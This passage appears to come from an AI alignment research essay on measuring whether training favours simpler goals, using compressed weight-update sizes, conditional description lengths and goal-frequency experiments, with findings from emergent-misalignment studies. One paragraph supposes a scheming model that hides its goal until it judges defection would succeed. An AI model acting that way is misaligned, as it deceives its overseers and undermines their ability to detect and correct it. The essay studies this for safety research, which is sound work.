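An update's compressed size is an upper bound on the length of its shortest description. Comparing two compressed sizes therefore reliably shows which goal is simpler only if both exceed the shortest descriptions by similar amounts. For example, updates that compress to 9,000 and 10,000 bits could have shortest descriptions of 300 and 200 bits, which would make the second goal simpler despite its larger compressed size.

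Using several compression methods would make the comparison more reliable. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* points out that different description-length measures may catch different regularities, and that none of the earlier ones catches them all. If quantization, low-rank factors, random subspaces and stored training examples all give the gold goal the smaller size, a weakness in one method can't explain the result. The planted exceptions would also provide a check on each method. If a method uses 30 bits per planted bit on one goal and 10 on the other, its sizes for the two goals are not comparable.

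All the methods could still miss the same regularity, such as an arithmetic rule that fits in one line of code but takes a network thousands of weights to carry out. Even then, the large size they measure could be a good guide to which goal training favours, because training also has to build the rule out of weights.

### Measuring tens of bits

The simplicity argument may depend on differences of about 50 bits, while the shortest updates in use often take kilobytes. Suppose the compressed updates for each goal average about 8,000 bits, with a standard deviation of 400 bits across seeds. Detecting a 50-bit difference between the two averages at two standard errors would take 512 training runs for each goal. More runs would reduce the random error, but they would not correct the bias if compression leaves more excess bits for one goal than for the other.

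Some complexity measures are far less precise than that. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance of drawing the 31-million-weight Pythia model at random as about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to a description length of 1.2 billion bits, more than it takes to store every weight at 32 bits. Their method tends to underestimate the volume of the region, so it overestimates the description length. They say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

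A better approach might be to describe each trained model given the other. If A and B are the two models and W is their shared base, then

K(A|W) − K(B|W) ≈ K(A|B, W) − K(B|A, W)

If turning the coin collector into a gold collector takes a minimum of 200 bits, and the reverse takes a minimum of 150, the gold goal is about 50 bits more complex. Neither measurement includes what the two models share, so the compressed files should be shorter and their errors smaller. But the approximation is accurate only to within a term that grows with the logarithm of the lengths, which could be ten bits or more. Compression would also give only upper bounds on these minimums.

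Describing each goal in a prompt could reduce its size to tens of bits, since "collect coins" and "collect gold objects" are only a few words long. But a prompt's length shows how easy the goal is to put into words for a model that follows instructions. Training on rewards might build the same goal into a model quite differently.

The test could still rule out large differences. If one goal needed a million extra parameters to represent a new concept, as in Carlsmith's first upper limit, compression should detect the difference. If the planted exceptions showed that the method could detect a 1,000-bit difference, finding none that large would be evidence against a saving of that size, though a 50-bit difference could still exist.

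### Goals that rarely affect behaviour

A limit on average loss lets a compressor delete behaviours that matter only in rare situations, which could include the pursuit of a goal. The proposed test avoids this by setting a separate limit on loss in games where the two goals lead to different behaviour. The researchers know which games to use because they chose the goals. They would not know which situations to use if they were trying to discover a model's goal, and a scheming model might reveal its goal only when it judged that defecting would succeed.

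Even planted goals need to be tested on a wide range of questions. Researchers often measure emergent misalignment with Betley and colleagues' set of eight questions, but good answers to those are weak evidence of good answers to others. Experiments with weaker penalties by Turner, Soligo and colleagues suggest that it is also useful to scale up each weight change and see whether a different goal appears.

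### Goals and abilities in the same weights

The size of an update may reflect new abilities as well as a new goal. An agent that learns to collect gold may also become better at recognizing it. If the base model recognizes coins more easily than gold, the update for gold will be larger than the update for coins, even if specifying gold as the goal takes no more bits than specifying coins.

Researchers could reduce this problem by first training W to recognize both kinds of object and to collect either when asked, so that the later updates would mostly have to select a goal. To check this, they could ask each trained model to pursue the other goal and see whether both still do so equally well. But the initial training could determine the result, because the goal that W had practised more might need the shorter update. They should therefore vary the amount of practice on each goal and see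 whether the same goal still needs the shorter update.

Some behaviours may not have a separate goal. Drake and Eberstadt found that removing a model's misalignment direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent. When they pushed a model away from that direction while training it on bad medical advice, the rate rose from about 24 to 50 per cent. They conclude that the direction can be part of a solution spread through the network. In such cases, the size of a weight difference can still measure the whole behavioural change, but nobody could tell how much of that size belonged to the goal.

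### The update that training finds

Training does not search all possible updates for the shortest. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on insecure code. When they trained a low-rank adapter, 3.4 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with only 0.3 per cent when they trained all the weights on the same data. They think general misalignment is a shortcut that lowers the loss when the update has little capacity, and that training all the weights provides enough capacity for a narrow solution.

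If so, training finds the shorter solution mainly when the model has little capacity for a longer one. But capacity can't fully explain the result, because a model with full training on bad medical advice still gave misaligned answers about 22 per cent of the time. Their study also covers only one family of models, and some of its results come from a single seed.

The learning-rate schedule seems to matter less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank adapters on risky financial advice with several schedules. No run gave clearly better general behaviour at an equal or lower training loss. This fits the view that training reliably favours the general solution, at least with adapters.

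How quickly an agent learns a goal can also depend on factors other than the goal's description length. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that proxy goals are easier to learn partly because they may use simpler features and partly because they may give rewards more often. An agent might therefore learn a proxy first even if the proxy has a longer description than the intended goal.

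Measuring description length relative to the training method might better predict which goal training produces. The area above the final loss is only a heuristic for program length. But *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that, apart from a correction term, this area is an upper bound on a description length based on how likely the training method is to produce the final weights. That description length is closer to the code that the simplicity argument needs. However, an upper bound can't by itself establish which of two goals is simpler.

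The most direct check is to train many agents only on games where both goals lead to the same behaviour, then count how often each goal appears. If 90 out of 100 agents collect gold and 10 collect coins, training favours gold by log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Researchers could repeat this for many pairs of goals and see whether the preference grows with the difference in compressed size. A 50-bit preference would be too strong to measure this way, since the less likely goal would appear about once in 10¹⁵ runs. But experiments with small differences in compressed size could show how much each extra bit reduces a goal's chances.
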